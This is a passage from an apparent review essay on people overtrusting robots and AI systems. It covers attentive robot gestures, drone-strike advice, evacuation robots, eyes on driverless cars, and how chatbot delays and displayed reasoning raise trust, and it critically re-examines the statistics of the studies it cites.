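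The two experiments differ in robot, setting and manner, so feedback may not be the whole explanation. Students also had some feedback on the dog, since they saw it fail at the search when a cube plainly did not help with the message, but many still trusted it on the puzzles. An experiment that gave feedback on the attentive dog's puzzle answers would show how long that trust lasts.

### Keeping trust through errors

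Manor and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect. In their hypothetical example, a warehouse robotic arm that leans, gazes and makes cheerful gestures at the right moments could help maintain the trust of the person working with it, even if it makes occasional errors. They consider this especially valuable for robots that learn on the job, since people may reject them before they have had time to improve.

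This argument has some force when people give up too quickly on a good machine. Suppose a robot arm picks the right item 95% of the time, and a worker picking alone manages 85%. If she stops using the arm after one bad pick, she will make ten more mistakes per hundred picks. A friendly gesture that persuades her to keep using the arm helps her, even if it gives her no information about the arm.

But in the experiment, attentiveness preserved trust in an incompetent dog that found one useful cube and then answered only 44% of the puzzles correctly. The experiment did not test a good machine that made occasional errors. Gestures that protect trust in an arm that is right 95% of the time would presumably also protect trust in one that is right 44% of the time. Before adding such gestures, a designer has to know that workers trust the arm too little and will continue to do so as it changes. With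 a learning robot, this is hardest to know at the start, when it makes the most errors.

The kind of error also matters. A wrong item only requires a return trip, but a worker at the assembly bench who has learned to forgive dropped brackets because the robot arm makes friendly gestures may also become less wary of its movements.

### Lamps, listening and warmth

The dog experiment built on a simpler one with the same lamp-like robot, reported in *Attentiveness* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2024). Students described their plans for the future while the robot looked at them and leaned towards them, behaved inattentively, or did neither. Students who met the attentive robot reported higher cognitive and affective trust than the other two groups. More of them said that it would "be there for them", and they stayed closer to it. The effect on distance should also be tested with a robot that can hurt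 people.

Some students said the lamp's attentive behaviour implied that it could handle complex tasks, although it had shown no skill. An attentive manner therefore seems able to make people believe in an ability they have seen no evidence of, as well as to protect such beliefs after a failure. Competence did not have a similar effect on affective trust in the experiment with puzzles and feedback. Even the lamp that was always right gained almost no affective trust, and only one of its ten students would have relied on it for support.

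Experiments on listening have had similar results. Manor and colleagues summarise one by Anzabi and Umemuro, in which a humanoid robot gained both kinds of trust when it listened with signs of interest and empathy. But when the same researchers also varied a robot's competence, in *Influence of Social Robots' Benevolence and Competence on Perceived Trust* (2023), people rated the benevolent but incompetent robot above the other versions for affective trust, but not for cognitive or general trust. This experiment is the closest precedent for the dog, and it does not show the same compensation.

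The two results may be compatible because a robot can be benevolent without being attentive, that is, without following people around or reacting to what they find. The experiment may also have measured cognitive trust poorly, since competence did not significantly affect it either, which is odd for a measure of belief in a robot's ability.

*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) compared competence and warmth in two online experiments with about 155 people each. Participants watched a one-minute video of the robot Pepper at a shell game and rated on a seven-point scale how much faith they would have in its solutions. Faith averaged 3.03 when Pepper guessed right three times out of four, and 2.10 when it guessed right only once. In the other experiment, Pepper advised a human player, and faith averaged 3.40 for a warm version and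 2.90 for a cold one.

Manor and colleagues cite the warmth result as evidence that attentive, empathetic behaviour builds cognitive trust, but the two versions of the robot differed in much more than empathy. The warm robot consoled the player, gave correct advice and cheered when she won, while the cold robot belittled her, misled her into losing and gloated. Viewers therefore had good reason to trust the cold robot less, whether or not it was paying attention.

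Some versions of the same videos gave Pepper a name, a voice and gestures, which makes them a better test of manner. These features did not significantly affect trust in either experiment. In the first, they raised Pepper's competence rating from 3.35 to 3.79 out of 7, although Pepper guessed equally well with and without them. Christoforakos and colleagues had not predicted this difference, and its p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence.

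### Random advice in a simulated strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a robot's advice was random, so any reliance on it was overtrust. Participants played the operator of an armed drone and had to destroy enemies without harming civilians. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

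Each of the 12 trials went as follows:

1. Eight aerial photographs flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each one that marked its occupants as enemies or civilians.
2. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident she was.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed. It disagreed on half of the trials, regardless of who was right.
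4. The participant answered again, rated her confidence again, and then fired a missile or withdrew.

In the first study, 135 students worked with a life-size humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. The robot turned towards the photographs when they appeared, as though attending to them, but its software did not process images. Every student saw this attentiveness cue, so the study cannot show how much the cue affected the results.

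When the robot disagreed, students reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Students who heard the robot agree became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the robot agreed and disagreed at random. The robot's physical presence made no difference to their decisions.

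Students who changed their answers had been only about 49% confident in them, and the robot had told them that it was programmed to process this kind of imagery. Anyone who believed that had good reason to defer to the robot when unsure. So part of the overtrust came from a false statement about the robot's abilities, which the robot could have made without any gestures.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from so much disagreement that the robot was faulty. But few people could have told this from 12 trials without feedback. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a student who was right 72% of the time on about 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 32% of trials, or about four in 12, compared with the six disagreements that students encountered.

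### How much responsiveness added

The second study varied the robot's social behaviour. Online, 423 people did the same task with one of three on-screen robots. One was the humanoid from the first study, which reacted to each choice with speech, facial expressions and gestures. Another was a motionless device with cameras that gave the same spoken reactions. The third was the same device, but during the task it only displayed its verdict in a text box. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgements at these rates:

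| Robot | Reversals |
|---|---|
| Responsive humanoid | 67.9% |
| Responsive device | 68.9% |
| Unresponsive device | 65.1% |

Responsiveness therefore raised deference by about three or four percentage points from 65%, so most of the overtrust occurred without it. Adding a humanlike body to the spoken reactions had no further effect.

Even those few points are uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues report that the robot's type and its feedback interacted significantly, and they take this to mean that people reversed more often when a responsive robot disagreed. The published model does not support this if its variables are coded as the paper describes, with 1 for disagreement and 1 for a reversal. On that coding, the model's intercept and the effect of disagreement give

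log-odds of reversal = −1.80 + 6.67 = 4.87

which is a reversal rate of about 99% for the unresponsive device, not 65%. The interaction terms are also negative, so they would mean that responsive robots persuaded people less.

The numbers make sense if the software reversed 0 and 1 throughout, as some statistical programs do by default. The 99% is then the rate at which people kept their answer after the robot agreed, which is close to the 97.8% in the data. But on this reading, other terms in the model measure the differences between robots after a disagreement, and neither difference is significant (p = 0.331 and 0.244). The significant interactions come largely from trials where the robot agreed, on which people hardly ever changed their answers.

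This recoding is an inference from the published figures, but a rough calculation supports it. Each robot disagreed on about 850 trials in total, so the gap of 2.8 points between the humanoid and the unresponsive device is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

The responsive robots also differed from the other in more than attentiveness. They spoke their verdicts while the other displayed text, and they put some social pressure on people, for example by thanking them for changing their minds. If these differences together added only three or four points, attentive behaviour alone probably added less in this task.

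People's ratings may explain this result. They gave all three robots about 4 out of 5 for intelligence, with no significant differences. They also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, though they had seen no evidence of either. Those who thought the robot more intelligent reversed more often, but responsive behaviour did not make it seem more intelligent. People assumed the robot was competent from the start, so their trust here hardly depended on inferring competence from attentiveness.

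This may also explain why manner mattered so much more with the dog. Students had watched it fail at the search, which could have lowered their trust, but its attentiveness seems to have helped sustain that trust. The lamp was a simple object that people expected little of, so their opinion of it could easily improve. The robots in the strike task looked capable and never visibly failed. No reported experiment has told participants in that task when the robot was wrong, but if this explanation is right, doing so would lower their reliance on all three robots, though less for the responsive ones.

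### Warnings that the robot may be wrong

The students with the dog and the participants in the strike task relied on their robots too much, even though they knew the robots could make mistakes. Before each task, a researcher told the students that the dog was still in training and might get things wrong. The drone adviser told participants that it was fallible and that the final decisions were up to them.

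Neither experiment had a group that received no warning, so people might have relied on the robots even more without one. But the warnings clearly did not prevent overtrust. They were also vague. "May make mistakes" applies both to a robot that is wrong once in a thousand trials and to one that guesses, so a person who hears it still has to estimate the error rate from something else. Students seem to have used the dog's search record and manner, and people in the strike task probably used the robot's description of its own software.

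A warning might even make an error easier to forgive, because a student who already knows that the dog is learning would expect mistakes such as a useless cube. Researchers could test this conjecture by giving the warning to only half of the participants.

### Expressions of regret

Robots can also display attention to their own mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot that made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike expressions and speech seemed more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no error. The experimenters thought the reaction made the robot seem aware of the situation.

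Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, followed trust through a sequence of successes and failures. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. It first succeeded and looked glad. Then it failed, on purpose, after which it looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event, having started at 65.3:

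| Task | After success | After failure | After apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

After the apology, students regained (65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 44% of the trust they had lost in the robot for the fetching task, and 38% for counting. Every student saw the apology, so it is unclear how much of the recovery, if any, came from the passage of time or from answering the same 14 questions again. Measuring that would have required a group whose robot failed and said nothing.

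In the fetching task, ratings of how friendly, supportive and communicative the robot seemed returned to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its reliability and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. These students separated manner from ability better than those with the dog did, but they still rated the robot roughly ten points more reliable after an apology that contained no evidence about its reliability.

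Willingness to use the robot depended more on its record. Although it apologised after each failure, 90% of the students would have given it another chance at a similar task after one failure, but only 63% after two. Some of the more sceptical students said that on a noisy building site they would rather the robot fixed the problem than expressed regret. Among the five students with the least favourable attitudes to robots, trust in the fetching task fell further after the apology, but the group is too small to show more than a possible effect.

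The wording of an apology may affect which kind of trust it restores. *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people found a robot more capable if it acknowledged its mistake and said it intended to fix it, but more likeable if it simply apologised. The impression of capability would be justified if the robot had detected the error itself, since a robot that notices a missing brick can go back for it. Naderi and colleagues scripted both the failure and the apology in their experiment, so the apology was not evidence that the robot had noticed its mistake.

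## Simulated danger: faulty robots and cars with eyes

The students who trusted the robotic dog too much risked only a wrong answer to a puzzle. The same misplaced trust could do far more harm in a burning building, at a locked door or on a road. Experimenters have simulated all three situations, mostly with machines that had few or no attentiveness cues.

### Following a robot out of a building

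Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire for 26 people. Each participant first followed a robot to a conference room. For half of them, the robot guided badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered it into the wrong room, where it circled twice before going to the right one. While the participant read an article behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

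This surprised the researchers, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. But only 13 people had seen the robot guide badly. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, all 13 people in a group that size would follow it about 5% of the time. The experiment shows that most people would follow, but it can't rule out a modest effect of the earlier mistakes.

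Following the robot may also have been sensible. The smoke was in the hallway participants had entered through, and the robot was pointing to another way out. Someone who didn't know the building could reasonably assume that an emergency robot had a map of it, even if the robot had got lost on the way to a meeting.

The smaller follow-up experiments are better evidence of overtrust. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed it in the emergency. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter. Some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it. Only 16 of the project's 42 volunteers took part in the follow-ups.

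The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. Relying on such warnings looks doubtful if people follow a robot minutes after hearing that it has broken down. But participants began to question the robot's directions when it made obvious errors during the emergency, so the timing of a warning may matter.

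Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites a less persuasive robot, a physical one that influenced only about 12% of the evacuees in another team's simulated evacuation. That team was studying crowds, where people can follow one another instead of the robot.

### Odd requests from a faulty home robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a robot asked people to do things that could damage a friend's property. The 40 participants came to a house for lunch with a supposed friend, who was out, and found the friend's robot there instead. For one group it worked correctly. For the other it misread a choice they had made and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then made four requests:

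1. Throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters.
2. Pour orange juice into a plant.
3. Pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe.
4. Log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot supplied.

People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as they were with the working robot. Their willingness depended more on the request, including whether they could undo its effects. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the faults protected people, even though the faults hardly changed what people did.

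*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) analyses the participants' explanations, which make it doubtful that trust was the main reason. Of the 40 participants, 26 said, in effect, that they were just following instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or would not normally act that way, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. A person who bins the letters for that reason is trusting the university, and might refuse the same request from a robot she had bought herself.

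*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) reports a similar gap between belief and behaviour. It asked what people would do when a family healthcare robot contradicted their memory. Many were still likely to follow its recommendation when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot explained itself a lot or a little. The paper suggests that people comply because accepting an instruction takes less effort than questioning it. This explanation doesn't require them to believe that the robot is competent, let alone attentive.

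### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, avoided one of these problems by testing people who did not know that they were in an experiment. They put a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot without a face, at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers in behind them. As people approached, it said "Hello! Would you let me in?" A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies from a short script. In some trials it started inside and asked to leave. In others it carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub. Altogether, 108 people met it in 72 trials, and they helped it this often:

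| What the robot asked | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies raised the rate at which people on their own admitted the robot from 19% to 76%. Without them, people often said they didn't know what the robot was for. Groups were much more willing than individuals to admit the plain robot, perhaps because each member felt reassured by the others. Booth and colleagues had expected people to be more careful about letting the robot in than letting it out, but the difference was not significant, and with so few trials only a very large difference would have been significant.

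In 15 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. People helped in 51% of the other trials. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents expected somebody else, such as the security guard, to deal with the danger. The interview questions may also have contributed to the difference. The researchers asked people who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations", but asked people who had refused why they had refused, which gave the helpers more of a prompt to mention a fear. The difference may also be due to chance (p = 0.078).

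It is too simple to count every case of someone letting the robot in as overtrust, as Booth and colleagues do, because one woman said she helped it only to share a video of it. But people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (r = 0.38), so trust was probably part of the explanation. People are also careless about doors when no robot is involved. The paper cites a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The agents succeeded much more often than the plain robot did with people who were alone.

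### Trust that grows with experience

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) modelled an encounter with the robot iCub on the methods of social engineers, who manipulate people into giving up information or access. The robot first asked participants a series of private questions, then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and finally tried to get them to gamble the money they had won. Participants tended to disclose sensitive information, follow the robot's suggestions and gamble.

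Since the clues were reliable, participants had good reason to trust iCub about the treasure, but not about a bet. This looks like the same failure of functional specificity as with the robotic dog. However, the money was a windfall, and some people might have enjoyed gambling it without any encouragement.

Experience with a single task can also produce overtrust, as Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) showed in *The Development of Overtrust*. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day participants chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth, it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant took the jungle trip on all three.

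| | Trust (0–10) | Checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Before the trip, participants had seen good or bad customer reviews and a video of the robot succeeding or failing. Their first trust ratings were 6.5 after the video of success and 3.5 after the video of failure, but the gap shrank to less than a point after a week of successful feeding. Neither the reviews nor the videos significantly affected the number of checks or deaths.

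Participants averaged 10.7 checks each, enough to save every cat, since nine checks spaced three days apart would have caught any three-day failure. Even with checks on random days, only about a quarter of the cats should have died. Despite the average, many people must therefore have more or less stopped checking by the fourth week.

Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment might seem unfair, since anybody would trust a machine that had worked so many times. Some increase in trust was reasonable, but three weeks without a fault are weak evidence against rare failures. A feeder that fails on one day in thirty, for example, has about an even chance of getting through 21 days without a fault. The same problem applies to the worker at the assembly bench, who could wrongly conclude from reaching past the robot arm without incident that it is safe, even if it had no eyes.

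### The baseline without attentiveness cues

These robots differed a good deal in how attentive they might have seemed:

| Study | Possible cues of attention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues | None beyond leading and pointing | All 26 followed |
| Salem and colleagues | Spoke to people as a host would; gaze not part of the test | Faults did not reduce compliance |
| Booth and colleagues | No face, but greeted and answered people | 19% to 80% let it in |
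| Aroyo and colleagues | A face with movable eyes, and personal questions | People tended to disclose and gamble |
| Ullrich and colleagues | None; it dispensed food | 58% of cats died |

The evacuation robot and the pet feeder are the clearest cases of heavy reliance without attentiveness cues, but other things about the machines can explain it. Booth and colleagues note that several people in the evacuation experiment gave the robot's lit sign, which read "Emergency Guide Robot", as a reason for following it. At the dormitory, the cookies and a brand name similarly gave people reasons to trust the robot. The pet feeder's owners had only its past performance to go on.

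An experiment that blames overtrust on a robot's gaze therefore has to subtract the reliance that people would have shown anyway:

added effect of a cue = reliance on wrong advice with the cue − reliance on the same advice without it

If 70% of people follow an attentive robot into a dead end and 65% follow the same robot with its eyes switched off, the eyes account for five percentage points. Reporting only the 70% would greatly overstate the danger of the eyes. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, most of the deference likewise remained when the robot was unresponsive.

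Everybody in the staged fire followed the plain robot, so an attentive one could not have done any better. The experiment therefore could not have shown an effect of gaze, however large, and its result is not evidence that the cues are harmless. The dormitory would be a better place to test for an effect, since only 3 of 16 people on their own let the plain robot in. Nobody knows how many would have done so if it had also had eyes, looked at them and nodded.

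Wagner describes a slightly closer test of attentiveness, a virtual evacuation in which a robot either stayed with the participant all the way to the exit or pointed towards the next robot along the route. In some versions, a crowd ran the other way. More people followed the robot that stayed with them. Staying close may have seemed attentive, but it also made the robot easier to follow, so the result does not isolate the effect of attentiveness.

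### Cars that seem to see pedestrians

Pedestrians often look for a driver's eyes before they step out. Driverless cars have no driver, so some designers have tried putting eyes on the car itself. In *Eyes on a Car* (2017), Chang and colleagues put large eyes on the front of a simulated car. People in virtual reality made correct crossing decisions faster when the car had eyes, and felt safer when the eyes looked at them. For *Can Eyes on a Car Reduce Traffic Accidents?* (2022), Chang and colleagues fitted a golf cart with large motorised eyes and showed 18 people immersive videos of it approaching. The eyes turned towards the pedestrian if the cart was going to stop and away if it was not. With the eyes, men made fewer dangerous decisions to cross and women made fewer unnecessary decisions to wait.

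The difference between men and women is based on only nine people of each sex and may not replicate. A more basic limit is that the cart's eyes were always accurate. The experiment shows that an accurate cue can help people cross safely, but it did not test what they would do if the eyes looked at them and the cart kept going.

Booth and colleagues cite an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which the more humanlike features a self-driving car had, the more people trusted it to perform competently. This inference of competence is step 3 of the chain from cue to unchecked machine, although the features were not specifically signs of attention.

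Two teams have tested what happens when a car's external display is wrong, though their displays used symbols and lights instead of eyes. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) summarises the earlier test, by Holländer and colleagues (2019). In some trials the car stopped but displayed a "halt" symbol, and in others it displayed a green walking figure but kept its speed. Ratings of trust and safety fell sharply after these errors, then recovered as soon as the display worked again. A quick recovery makes sense after a single fault in an otherwise good display, but it would be dangerous if the fault were likely to return.

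### A light that people had learned to trust

Kaleefathullah and colleagues measured whether 60 people would step into the road in front of an approaching car. The participants stood in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a room with a virtual street projected around them. A band of white light around the car pulsed to signal that the car was giving way. For one group, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other, a second after.

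In 18 of the first 36 trials, the light came on and the car gave way every time. In the other 18, the light stayed off and the car gave way six times. The light was therefore excellent evidence that the car would stop, and people reasonably trusted the car more when they saw the light. On trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h and would reach the pedestrian in under three seconds. Thirty-five per cent of the people in the analysis walked onto the road.

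The trials without the light provide the baseline that the robot studies lack. People in the analysis hardly ever stepped in front of a car that kept its speed without the light, so most of the 35% must be due to the light. This is much stronger evidence that a display causes overreliance than any of the robot-eye experiments provides.

The researchers had expected more errors in the group used to an early light. That group did cross earlier when the car gave way, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the light failed. Perhaps 18 correct signals were enough to make both groups stop comparing the light with the car's speed. The groups were also small, at 25 and 28, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

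After the failure, people reported high risk and lower trust. People can learn from a failure safely in a simulator, but the first failure on a real street could be fatal.

### "I see you" and "I am stopping"

The Leeds light signaled what the car was going to do, not whether it had detected anyone, so it is not an attentiveness cue in the strict sense. Eyes on a car suggest that it has detected someone, and people have to infer what the car will do. The golf cart's eyes conveyed both, because they looked at a pedestrian only when the cart was about to stop.

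A car may detect a pedestrian and carry on because it has right of way, or it may stop without having detected her. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car detects every pedestrian but gives way to only 60% of them. An "I see you" display would always be accurate, but a pedestrian who took it as a promise to stop would be wrong 40% of the time. Better sensors would not help her, since the car already detects every pedestrian.

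A car may also stop without detecting a pedestrian who wants to cross. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that it may be waiting at a red light or braking for someone farther down the road. The message "I am stopping" is then true, but the car may set off again while she is in front of it. She needs to know that it is stopping for her and will wait until she has crossed.

Eyes could in principle help with this last problem, because they can point at one person in a group, while a band of light is visible to everyone. But to be useful, they would have to depend on the software that decides whether the car waits, not just on the software that finds pedestrians. Likewise, the bench robot's eyes would have to depend on the software that controls its arm.

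A car has to slow down before it stops, so a pedestrian can check the message "I am stopping" by watching the car's speed for a second or two. She has no comparable way to check whether a car displaying "I see you" has detected her. A false "I see you" may therefore go unnoticed for much longer than a false "I am stopping". However, people who take "I see you" less literally might keep watching the car's speed. No experiment has yet compared the two messages when both are sometimes wrong.

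### What simulated danger can show

People in an experiment may do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. They may also assume that a university would not let a robot hurt them, since an ethics board is unlikely to approve a dangerous test. Salem and colleagues recognise both problems in their study. Eight participants mentioned the experiment without being asked about it, so more may have had it in mind. Someone who follows a robot through artificial smoke may have correctly judged that the building is safe.

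Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, write that people could panic and get hurt in a convincing staged emergency, but that making it less convincing leaves the data of uncertain value. They therefore use a virtual building with a fire or a gunman, in which the robot makes obvious navigation errors before the emergency begins.

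In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues explain how the design discourages mere obedience. The robot tells participants beforehand that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit, and has them choose one for practice. In a baseline condition, it announces the emergency and then switches off, which shows what people do without its advice. The team also compares a humanoid with a less humanlike robot, and has been adding suits that make simulated injuries hurt. Comparing the two robots could show what a humanlike body adds to the baseline, though a humanlike body is not the same as an attentive manner.

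Virtual reality seems to be a fair substitute for a staged emergency. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation in a matching virtual building and found that people's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in both. But nobody was in danger in either version, so the results leave open how people would behave in a real fire.

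Simulated harm did not seem to frighten everyone in the Leeds experiment. Seven of the 60 participants repeatedly walked out in front of cars that were not giving way, and the cars ran some of them over. The researchers excluded these seven from the main analysis because real pedestrians do not cross like that. The other 53 may also have been bolder than they would be on a street. If so, fewer than 35% would step out in front of a real car whose light had failed.

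Real danger could also increase reliance. Wagner argues that people in an emergency tend to be tense, confused and pliable, and may react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. People can also overtrust a machine without a laboratory's implied guarantee of safety. Ullrich and colleagues describe Tesla drivers who risked their lives by sleeping or playing games while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system they were supposed to supervise. The product's name may have reassured them, as a university's approval reassures a participant in a study.

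Simulations are more trustworthy for comparisons than for absolute rates. If everyone in the Leeds simulator was a little too bold, they were too bold both with and without the light, so the large difference between those trials is still informative. Ullrich and colleagues make the same argument for their imaginary cats. The argument is weaker when participants can guess which cue is being tested, as they could with the virtual Baxter, whose eyes were on in half of the trials. The dormitory study avoided this problem because each person or group met only one version of the robot and learned about the experiment afterwards.

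## Voice and text systems that seem to listen

A chatbot or voice assistant has no eyes to turn and no arm to watch. Its attentiveness cues are sounds, timing and words.

Each one suggests a particular kind of processing:

| Cue | What would make it true | How it can appear anyway |
|---|---|---|
| "Mhm" while the user talks | The software has processed her words so far | A pause or a fall in pitch triggers it |
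| A pause before the reply | The model is spending the time on her request | The server is busy, or a designer added a delay |
| A typing indicator | The model is generating the reply | An animation runs for a fixed time |
| A restatement of her point | The model has processed her message and kept its meaning | It copies her words back |
| A recalled detail | The software stored the detail and has retrieved it | The model makes a likely guess |
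| "I understand" | The reply depends on what she meant | The phrase is common in training text |
| "I have read your document carefully" | The whole document reached the model, and the answer depends on the relevant parts | The upload failed, or the software passed on only a few passages |
| Visible "thinking" text | The text shows the steps that led to the answer | The answer does not depend on the text |

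Most of the recent experiments on these cues test delays and "thinking" text, probably because commercial chatbots now display both.

### Waiting and "thinking"

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its replies began after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The software held the text back, so the longer waits involved no extra processing. People still rated the replies as more thoughtful after 9 seconds (6.09 out of 7) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking or processing.

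The delay did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the chatbot, how many prompts they sent or how often they copied its text. It seems to have improved their impression of the replies without making them rely on the chatbot more. But the tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, gave people no clearly wrong answers to accept, so the experiment had little chance of detecting overtrust.

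Tan and colleagues also describe earlier work in which users of image generators took a longer wait as evidence that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated identical images more highly after waiting longer. In another study, displaying "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust. Users learn almost nothing about their own request from that message, because it could appear with any request.

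A long wait sometimes does indicate that a system is doing more computation. Reasoning models, for example, often take longer because they generate intermediate text before they answer. But the user can't distinguish this from a slow connection.

Some chatbots fill the wait before a reply with a description of what they are supposedly considering. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a panel with "thinking" text for five seconds before the chatbot made a suggestion. The text emphasised empathy for one group and expertise for the other. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from the same prompt in all three groups.

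On a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, the chatbot scored 61.7 without the text and 71.6 with the expert version. The empathetic version made the chatbot seem warmer, but its score of 65.4 was not significantly higher than the score without text. Neither version significantly changed competence ratings. One participant said the text let her "trust that it was taking its time to answer me seriously", while others found it fake or patronising.

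The scale combined three questions about understanding with one about trust, so trust alone may have changed less than the combined score. The two groups that saw the text also waited five seconds longer, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest the wait itself could have helped.

Researchers have studied typing indicators less. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a mental health chatbot more empathetic when it replaced the usual indicator with short lines such as "That makes me sad". They also cite work in which people felt less judged by a chatbot that presented itself as unable to remember them. Some users may therefore become more guarded when a chatbot recalls a detail about them.

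### Reasoning on display

Unlike the "thinking" in that experiment, the reasoning that many models display contains arguments for their advice. It could therefore persuade people either by making the model seem careful or by giving them good reasons.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people would rely on an AI that they knew lacked important information. They asked 752 participants to predict which job candidates had been hired. Participants made a decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, both participants and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which most affected the outcome. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

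One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The others also saw a short or a long version of the AI's reasoning:

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it lacked the key rating | Gain in accuracy from having that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner only | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

This is better evidence of overtrust than a higher rating, because people had a specific reason to overrule the AI and did so less often. But the smaller gains come only partly from worse decisions in the second half. Displayed reasoning had also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when deferring to the AI was sensible, which left them less room to improve.

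Agreement was about the same whether people saw the long version, which gave three lines of reasoning for the recommendation, or the short version, which gave one. They may have responded to the AI showing any reasoning at all, or they may have found one argument enough.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured the acceptance of wrong answers directly. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong, and few participants could have solved the problems themselves. There were 25 people in each group, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement of whether the model was right. Four of the five groups are relevant here:

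| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and a defence written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

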